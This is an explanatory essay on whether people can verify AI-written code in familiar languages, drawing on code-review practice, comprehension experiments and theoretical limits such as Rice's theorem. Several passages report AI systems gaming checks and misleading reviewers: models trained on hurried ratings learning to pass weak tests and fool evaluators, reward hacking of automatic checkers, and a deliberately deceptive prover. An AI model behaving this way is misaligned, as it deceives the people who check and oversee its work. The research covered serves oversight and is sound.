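# Can humans verify AI-generated code written in familiar programming languages?

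## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Verifying AI-generated code means establishing, by any method, that it does what it should and nothing harmful. AI systems now write most new code at the leading AI companies, nearly all of it in languages that human programmers already read, such as Python, C and Rust. AI safety researchers raised the problem of verification earlier, but for code in an unfamiliar language. In 2023 OpenAI had a "superalignment" team, whose task was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI described research directions for a grants programme that began that December, and asked readers to imagine a future AI that submits an enormously complicated program, a million lines long and written "in a new programming language it devised". The team argued that people could not reliably tell whether such code followed instructions or was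 safe to run.

Elsewhere the team gave the same example without the invented language. In the team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) kept the million lines of code and wrote that people could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the model answers questions about the code honestly, or whether the code is safe to execute. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the public announcement of the programme, and *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a post about the paper, also omit the language. The post describes the concern as code that is "very hard even for expert humans to understand". The conference version of the paper (Burns and colleagues, 2024) also omits the words "superhuman" and "extremely", so its example covers any model that writes a million lines of complicated code.

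For Python and C, programmers have a grammar, a manual and experience of the mistakes people usually make, all of which a reader of an unknown, invented language lacks. Any remaining difficulty in verifying the code must come from the amount of code, from how its parts affect one another, or from facts the code does not contain, such as what the user wanted. The question is how great that difficulty is and whether people can overcome it.

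In May 2026, something close to the example happened in a known language. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun from Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the change added 1,009,272 lines and took eleven days. It touched 2,188 files, according to *AI Porting*, a German news report from heise. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asked how anyone could review a change of that size. He relied on a set of tests with more than a million checks, on further copies of Claude whose only job was to find faults, and on correcting the process whenever it produced bad code. He also read a lot of the new code beside the old, though he does not claim to have read it all. A translation is an easier case than the one OpenAI imagined, because anyone can compare the new version with the original. Even so, the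 rewrite introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, most of which came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

### From source code to a running system

Source code is the text in which programmers write a program. Other software, a compiler or an interpreter, turns that text into operations that a machine carries out. Suppose a librarian asks an AI system for a program that charges 25 cents a day for overdue books after a three-day grace period. The central part might look like this in Python:

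```python
def late_fee(loan):
    record(loan)
    if loan.days_late <= 3:
        return 0
    return min(0.25 * loan.days_late, 10)
```

The first line names a function, a piece of code that works on one loan. The second passes the loan to another function, `record`, defined elsewhere in the program. The remaining lines return a fee of zero if the book is at most three days late, and otherwise 25 cents for each day late, up to ten dollars. This code is legible, meaning that a trained reader can follow its words and syntax line by line. Comprehension requires more. Someone who comprehends a program can predict and explain what it does, including in cases nobody has tried.

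A specification states what a program must do, and people or machines can check the program against it. The librarian's request is a loose specification. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might enter a book that is two days late and check that the fee is zero.

Programmers who share a body of code rarely change it directly. On GitHub, a website where many of them keep their code, they make a pull request, which is a change submitted for approval. The author first saves the changes on a branch, a separate line of development. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that the author then opens the request, discusses it with colleagues and merges the branch into the main code once the required reviews and checks are complete. Reviewers see the altered lines and the results of automatic checks such as tests.

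Code review is the examination of a proposed change, by a person or a system, before it is merged. Besides finding faults, it has three aims that Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, lists from earlier research: enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. Human reviewers seem to spread their attention across several aims. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers and found that over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments concerned faults or improvements, while people also commented on understanding, testing and passing on knowledge.

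A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. It uses a language model in a loop, where the model reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and receives the results until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. For example, a user can give GitHub's agent, Copilot, a task in plain words. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can then research the existing code, plan, make changes on a branch and open a pull request. The pull request goes through much the same process as a person's, with some extra precautions. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that, by default, certain automated processes do not start on the agent's changes until a person allows them, because those processes may have access to passwords and other secrets. If a project requires approvals, approval from the user whose review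 Copilot requested does not count, so someone else must approve the changes.

People do different things at the review stage. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise agents, counts how many tests pass and then tries out the new feature by hand, neither of which involves reading the code.

After a merge, many teams first install the new version in staging, a private copy of the live system, and try it there before releasing it to users. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) follows a healthcare platform on which every change went through tests, review by a separate agent, staging and explicit approval by the human operator before it reached production, the live system that the practice uses. Other teams have removed most of the steps that wait for a person. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes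 a project at OpenAI in which the company's agent, Codex, can start from a single prompt and reproduce a fault, repair it, open the pull request, answer the reviewers' comments and merge the result. It consults a person only where the task needs judgment.

### Four things to establish

Someone checking the library's program may want to know what each line does, whether the program does what was requested, whether it does anything else, and why it is written the way it is. They can know one of these without knowing the next.

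A reader who can explain every line of `late_fee` knows that it charges a dollar for a book four days late. She can't tell from the code whether the librarian meant that or meant charging to begin on the fourth day, which would make the fee 25 cents. Both are fair readings of "25 cents a day after a three-day grace period", so she has to ask the librarian.

Suppose the librarian confirms the dollar and approves the ten-dollar limit, which the request never mentioned. A tester then runs the function on books from zero to a hundred days late, and every fee matches what the librarian agreed to. This is good evidence that the program meets the clarified request. But the tests check only the fee, so they would still pass if `record` copied each borrower's name and reading history into a file that anyone in the building can open. To rule that out, someone must read `record` and every function it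 calls, or restrict what the program can access.

Suppose somebody does read it and finds that `record` only adds one to a yearly count of loans. The program charges the right fees and does nothing else. That person still doesn't know why the fee stops at ten dollars. A local rule may set that limit, a paperback may cost about that much, or the AI may have copied the figure from similar programs. A program's design rationale is the set of reasons for building it one way and not another. These reasons matter when someone wants to change the program, because a library that raises the limit to twenty dollars could break a rule its staff have forgotten. Larger programs also have a strategic intent, which is the overall aim of the program and may not be stated in any single part of it.

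A competent reader can misunderstand even a single line of code. One of the faults in Bun came from a line that checked a condition and also added a file to an internal list. In Zig, the whole line runs in every version of the program. The Rust line looks almost identical, but Rust's compiler removes that kind of check, including the step that added the file, from the version that users receive, so the fault did not appear in developers' own test versions.

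Two of the three worries that Burns and colleagues list fall under these four headings. Following the user's intentions is a matter of meeting the request, and safety depends largely on what else the code does. The third worry is whether the AI answers questions about the code honestly. A verifier could try to settle all four by asking the AI that wrote the program, but would then need a reason to believe its answers.

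### Why it matters for training and for use

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If the raters misjudge code, training rewards whatever misled them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed this happening with short Python programs. They found that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this habit, they trained a small model with a reward for programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. Ten students with Python experience judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. They approved the later programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although correctness barely rose, and the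 share of their verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The later programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people commonly look for.

The model was tiny by today's standards and the judges were students in a hurry, so the percentages are weak evidence about professional reviewers now. The mechanism does not depend on either, and it worked in a language that every judge knew. Training on code now also uses automatic checkers, which score a program by its results. Models can exploit these too, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys this problem. Someone still has to judge whether the checker measures the right thing.

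A model trained on flawed ratings can still outperform the rater. Burns and colleagues showed this by training much stronger models on labels from a weak model, which stood in for the human rater. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve with correct labels. It usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to rating a model's work. None of these tasks involved reviewing a large program.

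In deployment, a wrong judgment harms the people who use the software. The operator of the platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied had no formal training in software engineering, and the system handled scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking for a healthcare practice. She could open a page in staging and see whether it worked, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. Several of the automatic monitors meant to detect such problems checked only that intermediate steps had occurred. One audit stopped running without producing any failure. Another monitor classified a long but legitimate task as a breakdown and repeatedly triggered a repair, which disrupted operations. This is one operator and one system, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that her safeguards reduced the number of faults. The case does show that a person can judge the visible parts of a program correctly and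 still miss faults elsewhere. Experienced programmers have similar fears. In a survey conducted for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for overseeing coding agents, 13 of 21 regular users of such agents worried about subtle faults that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

### Three positions

One position is that enough competent reviewers, given enough time, can verify AI-written code as they would any other code. A second is that code can be too large and complex for any number of reviewers to verify, even if they all know the language. A third is that nobody needs to read the code, because tests, proofs and AI reviewers can establish what matters.

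GitHub says that a pull request from Copilot deserves "the same thorough review as any contribution", which assumes that reviewers can check it. Burns and colleagues doubt that such review can work on a million lines of complicated code. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the review can be divided. If separate people can check thousands of smaller parts, and their results together show whether the whole program is sound, then the obstacle is finding enough reviewers. If the important faults lie in how distant parts interact, more reviewers will not help much.

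Monperrus shares the doubt about human reviewers but concludes that agents should review most changes instead. He argues that people approve an agent's code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives only the appearance of assurance. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. He offers no new experiment, but Lopopolo's project at OpenAI comes close to testing the idea. In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests. An agent wrote all of the roughly one million lines of code, and human review was optional. The engineers still decided what to build, turned user feedback into requirements, and judged the outcome. Lopopolo writes that the team does not yet know how well the design of such a system will stay coherent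 over years.

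## How programmers get from readable code to an understanding of it

Whether reviewers can check AI-written code depends on how people come to understand code. Programmers spend much of their working time trying to understand code. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research that puts the share at about 70%. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) reports about 58%, based on recordings of 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours. Both figures predate coding agents. Someone who reviews an agent's work writes little code, so comprehension probably takes up a larger share of that job.

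Programmers read code bottom-up or top-down. Bottom-up readers go line by line, group lines that serve a single purpose into chunks, and then combine the chunks into an account of the whole, as *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) describes. Top-down readers start with a guess about what the code is for and look for details that confirm it. According to *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), eye-tracking and brain-imaging studies suggest that experts rely more on the top-down method and novices on the bottom-up one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) listened to ten programmers think aloud as they worked through 50 short problems. In 31 cases, the programmer read the English description first and then used the code to confirm it.

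In either direction, a reader has to recognise the syntax, trace how values change, use names and familiar patterns to guess what the code is for, and combine the parts into a mental model of the program. The reader can make a mistake at any of these steps, even in a three-line function.

### A function made of familiar words

```python
def add_item(x, basket=[]):
    basket.append(x)
    return basket
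```

Anyone who has taken a Python course can say what this function does in English. It takes an item and a basket, adds the item to the end of the basket and returns the basket. The `=[]` supplies an empty list if the caller doesn't provide a basket. So `add_item(1)` should return `[1]`, and it does. If the program then calls `add_item(2)`, the reader expects `[2]`, but the function returns `[1, 2]`.

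The second call returns `[1, 2]` because Python creates the empty list only once, when it runs the `def` line, and stores it with the function. Every call that leaves out `basket` uses this same list. `append` changes the list instead of making a new one, so the 1 from the first call is still there when the second call adds the 2. The function also returns the list itself, not a copy, so a caller who saved the first result, `[1]`, will find that it has become `[1, 2]` too.

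To predict this, the reader had to know when Python creates default values, that `append` alters a list in place, and that two names can refer to one list. None of this is written in the function. Experience can even mislead her, since many functions have a number as a default, such as `days=0`, and the same rule has no visible effect there because numbers can't be altered. The usual fix is to write `basket=None` and create a new list inside the function, where the code runs on every call.

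### What goes wrong at each step

Even the first step, recognising syntax, depends on the reader. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students who had completed one introductory course. Each student read five short Python functions written by Code Llama, an early code-writing model, and predicted the output of each for three inputs. They got all three right in 32.5% of the tasks. Eighteen students reported Python features they did not know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word, and 13 mentioned unfamiliar library functions. Professional Python programmers know these features, so the score is weak evidence of how well they would do. But a professional who moves to an unfamiliar library or a less common part of the language has some of the same difficulty.

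Some constructions confuse even people who know the language. Gopstein (2017), in *Atoms of Confusion*, defines confusion as what occurs when a programmer believes that code will behave differently from how it does. He and his colleagues searched for the smallest patterns in C that cause it. For example, `013` means eleven, because a leading zero marks a number in base eight. Their experiment, reported in *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), used 63 pairs of snippets, which averaged four lines each. One snippet in each pair contained a suspect pattern, and the other did the same thing in a plainer way. Each of 73 participants worked out by hand what 84 snippets would print. Of the 19 patterns tested, 15 led to significantly more errors than the plainer versions.

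*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) examined 14 popular C and C++ projects and found one of these 15 patterns every 23 lines on average. The rate may differ in AI-written code, but models learn from human code that includes them.

A reader who recognises every construction must still trace how the values change. One problem used by Zi and colleagues describes a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list. A faulty version reverses the words, sorts them and then reverses them again. If the list contains "ab" and "ca", the reader has to keep track of "ba" and "ac", then "ac" and "ba" (the correct output), and finally "ca" and "ab". People can keep only a few such values in working memory, and loops and branches add more. They can write the values down or run the code, but they can also stop tracing and assume that the code does what it should. Of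 the 32 students, 29 seem to have made this assumption at least once, since they gave the output that the description called for when the code produced something else. The researchers had told them that the code might contain faults.

Brain imaging also suggests that reading code differs from reading prose. In *Comprehension of Computer Code Relies Primarily on Domain-General Executive Brain Regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned people as they worked out what short programs would do. The programs were in Python or ScratchJr, a graphical language for children. A network of brain regions active in many kinds of demanding mental work responded strongly to the code. The regions that process language responded strongly to similar problems written as English sentences, but weakly or not at all to code. On this evidence, understanding even a short program in familiar words takes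 the kind of effort people spend solving problems.

Names and familiar patterns save some of that effort, because a reader who has guessed what a function is for can skip most of the tracing. The accuracy of that guess depends on the quality of the clues. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) gave professional developers six functions with either their original variable names or single letters. For three of the functions, the original names gave no significant advantage, which the researchers attributed to poor or even misleading names. In `add_item`, the name is accurate and the pattern looks conventional, so a reader has little reason to trace a second call.

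Kaufman and Murali's main experiment shows that programmers can mistake a nearly correct description of code for a correct one. They asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, to judge whether AI-written assertions correctly described what short functions return. An assertion is a line that states a condition and stops the program if the condition does not hold. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists share, each listed once. The incorrect assertion kept repeated elements from the first list, so it would reject some correct results. Only 10% of those who saw it noticed the error, while 92% accepted the correct version.

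The ten programmers who thought aloud often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This worked well when a clause was missing, but it works less well when every clause seems to be present and one of them behaves differently from how it reads. Twelve of the 50 responses relied at least partly on intuition, and seven of those were wrong.

The last step, joining the parts, requires facts from outside the lines on the screen. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four lines that call a function named `getCookie` to fetch the cookies for a web address, then add them to a request. The code is short and its names are clear, but a reader who does not know the library can't tell whether `getCookie` might return nothing, raise an error or change something elsewhere. The researchers also interviewed five experienced developers about a function from Phoenix, a database engine.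 Four did not understand it and asked to stop after about five minutes. The fifth understood it after about eight minutes, including time spent studying other code that the function used. One developer who had not fully understood the function still called it understandable, because he thought he only needed to know more about the surrounding system.

How much harm `add_item` does also depends on the surrounding system. In a script that calls the function once and stops, the shared list makes no difference. But if an online shop's server runs for weeks and calls `add_item` for each customer without passing a basket, one customer's purchases will appear in the next customer's basket. A reviewer who reads only the server code sees a call to a sensibly named function, while one who reads only `add_item` may notice the shared list but cannot know whether any calling code needs a new list each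 time. If two people divide the review, at least one of them has to know what the other's part assumes.

### Readability scores do not predict understanding well

If some measurable property of code predicted whether people would understand it, a team could accept clear code quickly and concentrate on the rest. Scalabrino and colleagues looked for such a property among 121 metrics, which covered the code itself (such as line length, nesting and published readability scores), its documentation and the reader's experience. They took 50 Java functions of roughly 30 to 70 lines from ten real systems and asked 63 people to read up to eight each, which produced 444 evaluations. Participants could look at related code and search the web before saying whether they had understood the function. Those who said yes answered three questions about the meaning of a name, the purpose of a call to another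 part of the system and the purpose of an outside component.

No single metric came close to predicting the answers. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1 and is near zero when they are unrelated. No metric had a tau stronger than about 0.16 with any measure of understanding, and 51 of the 73 metrics left after removing near-duplicates had practically no correlation with any of them. The strongest correlation with correct answers was the opposite of what one would expect, with readers giving slightly fewer correct answers about functions with a more coherent vocabulary. Models that combined metrics did better, but their predictions of a reader's score were still off by about one question in three.

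The study's 63 participants, 38 of them undergraduates, said they understood the function in about 69% of evaluations. In roughly three in ten of those cases, or about 20% of all evaluations, they then answered fewer than two of the three questions correctly. Some of these failures may reflect poor memory, because the function disappeared from the screen before the questions appeared. Scores also varied slightly more between readers of the same function than between functions for the same reader, and a metric calculated from the text alone misses the variation between readers.

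Later work has found a partial exception in Cognitive Complexity, a metric that gives worse scores to code with deep nesting and frequent breaks in its flow. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) tested the metric against data from earlier experiments. According to *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, the results showed that it reliably predicts how long people take to understand code and how hard they find it. That could help a team plan its reviewing time, but people can read code quickly, feel confident and be wrong about it. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, still report that metrics often correlate poorly with measured comprehension. They also report that models trained to predict comprehension have had limited accuracy, which they attribute to noise in the human data.

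Some of that noise comes from how comprehension is tested. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists several measures, including asking people about a program, asking how confident they are and having them edit the code. Another common test is predicting a program's output, but the answer doesn't always show whether someone understood the code. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues watched five students and nine professional C++ developers work through eight snippets each and questioned them afterwards. Some had given the right answer without understanding the code, and others had understood the confusing part but made an unrelated mistake. Similarly, a reader of `add_item` who assumes that all variables keep their values between calls would correctly predict `[1, 2]`, but for the wrong reason.

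### Understanding code that an AI wrote

By the usual readability scores, AI-written code is at least as readable as code written by people. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared their scores on two sets of tasks and found them generally similar. In one set, every model had a higher average score than the human programmers, and the models' versions scored higher in between 51% and 65% of the comparisons. Such scores predict understanding poorly, so experiments that measure comprehension directly are better evidence.

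Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java function alone, wrote another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of a third. To measure how well people understood the code, the researchers then planted small errors in all three functions, such as a minus in place of a plus, and asked the participants to find them.

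| Code | Errors found | Typical time per error found, after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with a chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own functions, compared with 34% in the functions they had made with the chatbot. Someone reviewing an agent's pull request has no such memory, and their situation is closest to the last row of the table, where an AI wrote two of the three functions. Participants also marked correct code as faulty more often in that condition, in 12.7% of their markings compared with about 3% in the other two.

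Many participants did not notice a gap in their own understanding. Before they searched for errors, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of the function they had made with the chatbot the same as that of the function they had written alone. Ten later admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. The chatbot was a fairly small model that often failed one of the three tasks on its first attempt, so participants had to work with its code and correct it. A current agent would probably have got these tasks right the first time, giving participants less reason to read the code.

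In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an AI agent that edited their files directly. The others used an AI chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, without seeing their code, the students answered 12 questions about what it contained, what parts of it were for and how the page would behave if a part changed. The agent users had finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a difference researchers usually call large.

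The gap held for three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the page would change if a piece of code changed, which are the closest to prediction and which students could answer from the snippet in front of them. Some of the other questions tested whether students remembered which functions their files contained, which a reviewer could look up. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agent users lack a mental map of their program than that they cannot understand code they are shown. A mental map matters in a large program because a reader needs it to know where to look.

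Reviewing the agent's edits carefully may help. Students who accepted the edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for those who accepted them automatically by sending their next request. But these groups had only seven and six members, and the students who reviewed file by file also had stronger backgrounds. Even they scored below the average for the chatbot group. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) similarly found that programmers who used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase worked faster with it but understood the code no better.

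Length and repetition also affect readers. Among Balepur and colleagues' 27 agent users, those whose main file had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood their code better. This is only a correlation, and students who were already struggling may have asked the agent for more. The function that Scalabrino and colleagues' participants found easiest consisted largely of near-identical lines. One developer said repetition lets readers skip lines, but it also made him check whether every line passed the same value. An agent can repeat a block of code many times with one small difference, and a reader who skips the copies will miss it.

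AI systems also tend to explain their code, and these explanations can raise confidence without improving judgment. Kaufman and Murali showed some participants an AI-written comment describing the assertion in plain English. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. With comments that left out a condition, participants judged 54% of the assertions correctly, against 63% with no comment, though the researchers treat this difference as only suggestive. Participants were significantly more confident with the incomplete comments than with none, at 4.25 against 3.99 out of 5. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who judged well. The comments came from older models, and a better model would leave out fewer conditions. That alone may not help much, since complete comments did not significantly improve accuracy either.

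### Writing code that people can understand

Clear code still helps. In Gopstein's original experiment, programmers made fewer errors when the same computation was written more plainly. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites research in which some confusing patterns raised error rates by as much as 60%. Structure matters too. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes rested on the code for shorter periods when it had less nesting.

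A familiar language also comes with tools that its users have built to catch mistakes they made in the past. Pylint, a widely used program that checks Python code for common errors, warns about a default list like the one in `add_item`. Programmers can also add types, which state what kind of value each name may hold. If `add_item` declares that `basket` is a list of numbers, a type checker will reject a call that passes a word instead, and readers can see what `basket` should hold without working it out. The type checker won't catch the shared list, so programmers need Pylint for that. A new language would have neither tool until someone built it.

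AI can also rewrite code for a particular reader. Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, tracked the eyes of 25 participants as they read messy code. The system inferred what kind of difficulty each reader was having from signs such as long pauses or widened pupils, and passed this to GitHub Copilot with a request to improve the code. Participants understood the code more accurately and faster than when they wrote their own requests. They were also more accurate than with a fixed request, which assumed the reader was struggling in every way and so led to more rewriting than needed. Most participants rated their programming experience as average, and the snippets were short, so the method is unproven for expert reviewers and large programs.

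Developers could go further and train models to write for their readers. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to reach correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check, so they trained a large model, the prover, together with a small one, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with incorrect ones when it played a deceptive role, which gave the verifier practice in resisting deception. As training continued, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately. Training for legibility made the helpful model somewhat less accurate.

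The method is harder to apply to code because a school mathematics problem has one known answer, while a program has to behave correctly on inputs that nobody has listed. The judge also matters. When Wen and colleagues modelled the reward on hurried evaluators, programs became harder to read. Balepur and colleagues propose rewarding agents for readable code, but warn that models could learn to exploit readability metrics. Those metrics barely track understanding even when nobody is exploiting them, so a model could score well with code that people still misread. A more direct method would reward the model when readers correctly predict what its code does on new inputs. Collecting those predictions is slow and expensive, and a model can replace the readers only if it is misled by the same code that misleads people.

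## Limits in theory on reading behaviour off source code

The readers in the comprehension experiments were often hurried, inexperienced or overconfident, and better readers might have avoided their mistakes. Computer scientists have also asked what a reader with unlimited patience and perfect knowledge of the language could learn from a program's text. The limits they found apply to machines as well as people, but rule out less than they first seem to.

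### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. The function a program computes is the relation between its inputs and outputs, including any inputs on which it runs forever. A property is trivial if every such function has it or none does. "Returns zero for a book two days late" is non-trivial because some programs do this and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover "contains the word `return`", which is a property of the program's text and can be checked with a simple search.

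The proof builds on an older result. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such an algorithm as a Python function called `halts`. Then anyone could write this:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, `contrary` runs forever. Otherwise, `contrary` stops. When `contrary` is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so `halts` cannot exist.

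Rice showed that an algorithm for any non-trivial property would give us `halts`. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program has some such property. Assume that a program that never stops on any input lacks the property (if it has the property, the argument works with the opposite one). Some other program must have it, and we can call that program `good`. To find out whether a program `p` stops on an input `d`, we write a new program and give it to the checker:

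```python
def combined(x):
    run(p, d)
    return good(x)
```

If `p` stops on `d`, `combined` runs its second line and behaves exactly like `good`, so it has the property. Otherwise, `combined` never gets past its first line and lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether `p` stops on `d`, which no algorithm can do in general.

The argument also covers actions such as copying a file, if we count them as part of the output. If the second line instead copied borrowers' reading histories, a checker that could always detect such copying would also solve the halting problem. The same limit applies to human reviewers who follow a fixed procedure, because a computer could carry out that procedure.

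### A short program that nobody can settle

The theorem does not point to any particular program as hard to analyse, but short examples are easy to write. This one takes a positive whole number:

```python
def explore(n):
    start = n
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        if n == start:
            publish_records()
```

Suppose a function takes a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The function publishes a library's records only if the sequence returns to its starting number. A beginner can follow every line, but nobody knows whether any starting number would make the function publish the records.

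According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. A counterexample would be a number whose sequence either returned to it without reaching 1 or grew forever. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*, considers a proof out of reach with current techniques. He cites a computer search by Barina that found no counterexample below 2⁷¹, or about 2.4 billion trillion. In September 2026 Lech Mazur released a computer-checked proof that a fixed share of all numbers reach 1 quickly, but the full conjecture remains open, according to ProofAtlas, a website that collects such proofs.

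A tester could therefore run `explore` on every number anyone is likely to enter and never see it publish anything. The example shows that the behaviour of six readable lines can depend on a fact that nobody knows. It is not an example of what Rice proved impossible, because someone may still prove or disprove the conjecture.

### Counting the paths through a program

Real computers have limited memory, and a reviewer may care only about inputs up to a certain size. Rice's theorem does not apply to such limited questions, because a checker could in principle try every case, though there may be far too many to try.

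The `if` in `late_fee` is a two-way branch, where the program does one of two things. A program with 20 such branches, none of which restricts the others, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible paths. Someone who spent one second on each would need about 12 days. With 40 branches there are about 1.1 trillion paths, which would take roughly 35,000 years. A computer that checked a billion paths a second would finish the 40-branch program in about 18 minutes, but it would need 36 years for 60 branches and 38 million years for 80.

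Better algorithms don't need to try every path. A bounded question about whether any input can lead to a particular line translates into 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables to satisfy a list of short conditions. Many computer scientists had assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), that the worst cases of 3-SAT take exponential time. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the hypothesis is false. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler proof that followed a month later.

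*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the result to any computation that involves a series of choices. An ordinary machine can find out whether some series of choices over *t* steps leads to a given outcome in about 2^(*c*·*t*/√(log *t*)) time, where *c* is a constant. The practical gain is small, because √(log *t*) is only about 4.5 for a million steps and *c* could cancel that saving.

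Programmers avoid most of this work through modular reasoning, in which they check each part separately against a statement of what it should do. Suppose the library's program passes every fee through 20 functions in turn, one for student discounts, one for holidays and so on, each with one two-way branch. To be sure that the final fee is always between zero and ten dollars, a reviewer checks that each function returns a fee in that range whenever it receives one. This takes two checks per function, or 40 in all, and covers all 1,048,576 combinations. She must also check that nothing else changes the fee along the way.

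This approach fails when one part affects another in a way that the promises leave out. A reviewer might correctly establish that `add_item` returns a basket containing the new item, but miss that the basket may also contain another customer's purchases. A fuller promise would solve this problem, but for some code any useful promise would be about as complicated as the code itself. Encryption software, for example, is designed to mix its inputs until every part of the output depends on all of them. Programmers normally confine such code to a few small components.

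### Programs that hide how they work

An author could also try to make a whole program incomprehensible by obfuscating it, which means rewriting it so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* whether a perfect method could exist. It would have to preserve what the program computes without making it vastly larger or slower. It would also have to turn the program into a "virtual black box", so that a reader could efficiently learn from its text only what they could also learn by trying inputs and observing the outputs.

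"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" proves that no method can scramble every program so that its text reveals nothing beyond what running it would. The proof constructs programs whose text always reveals something more. In simplified form, such a program contains a secret password and a secret reply, and has two modes. In one mode, it gives the reply to anyone who enters the password. In the other, it takes a second program as input, runs that program on the password and reports whether the secret reply comes out. Someone who has the text, however scrambled, can feed the program to itself and get a yes. Someone who can only try inputs has no text to feed in, and would have to guess the password to tell this program from one that never gives the reply.

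Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and left open whether weaker forms of obfuscation could exist. One weaker form is indistinguishability obfuscation, which concerns two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input. The method succeeds if, after one of them is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it was with noticeably better odds than a coin toss.

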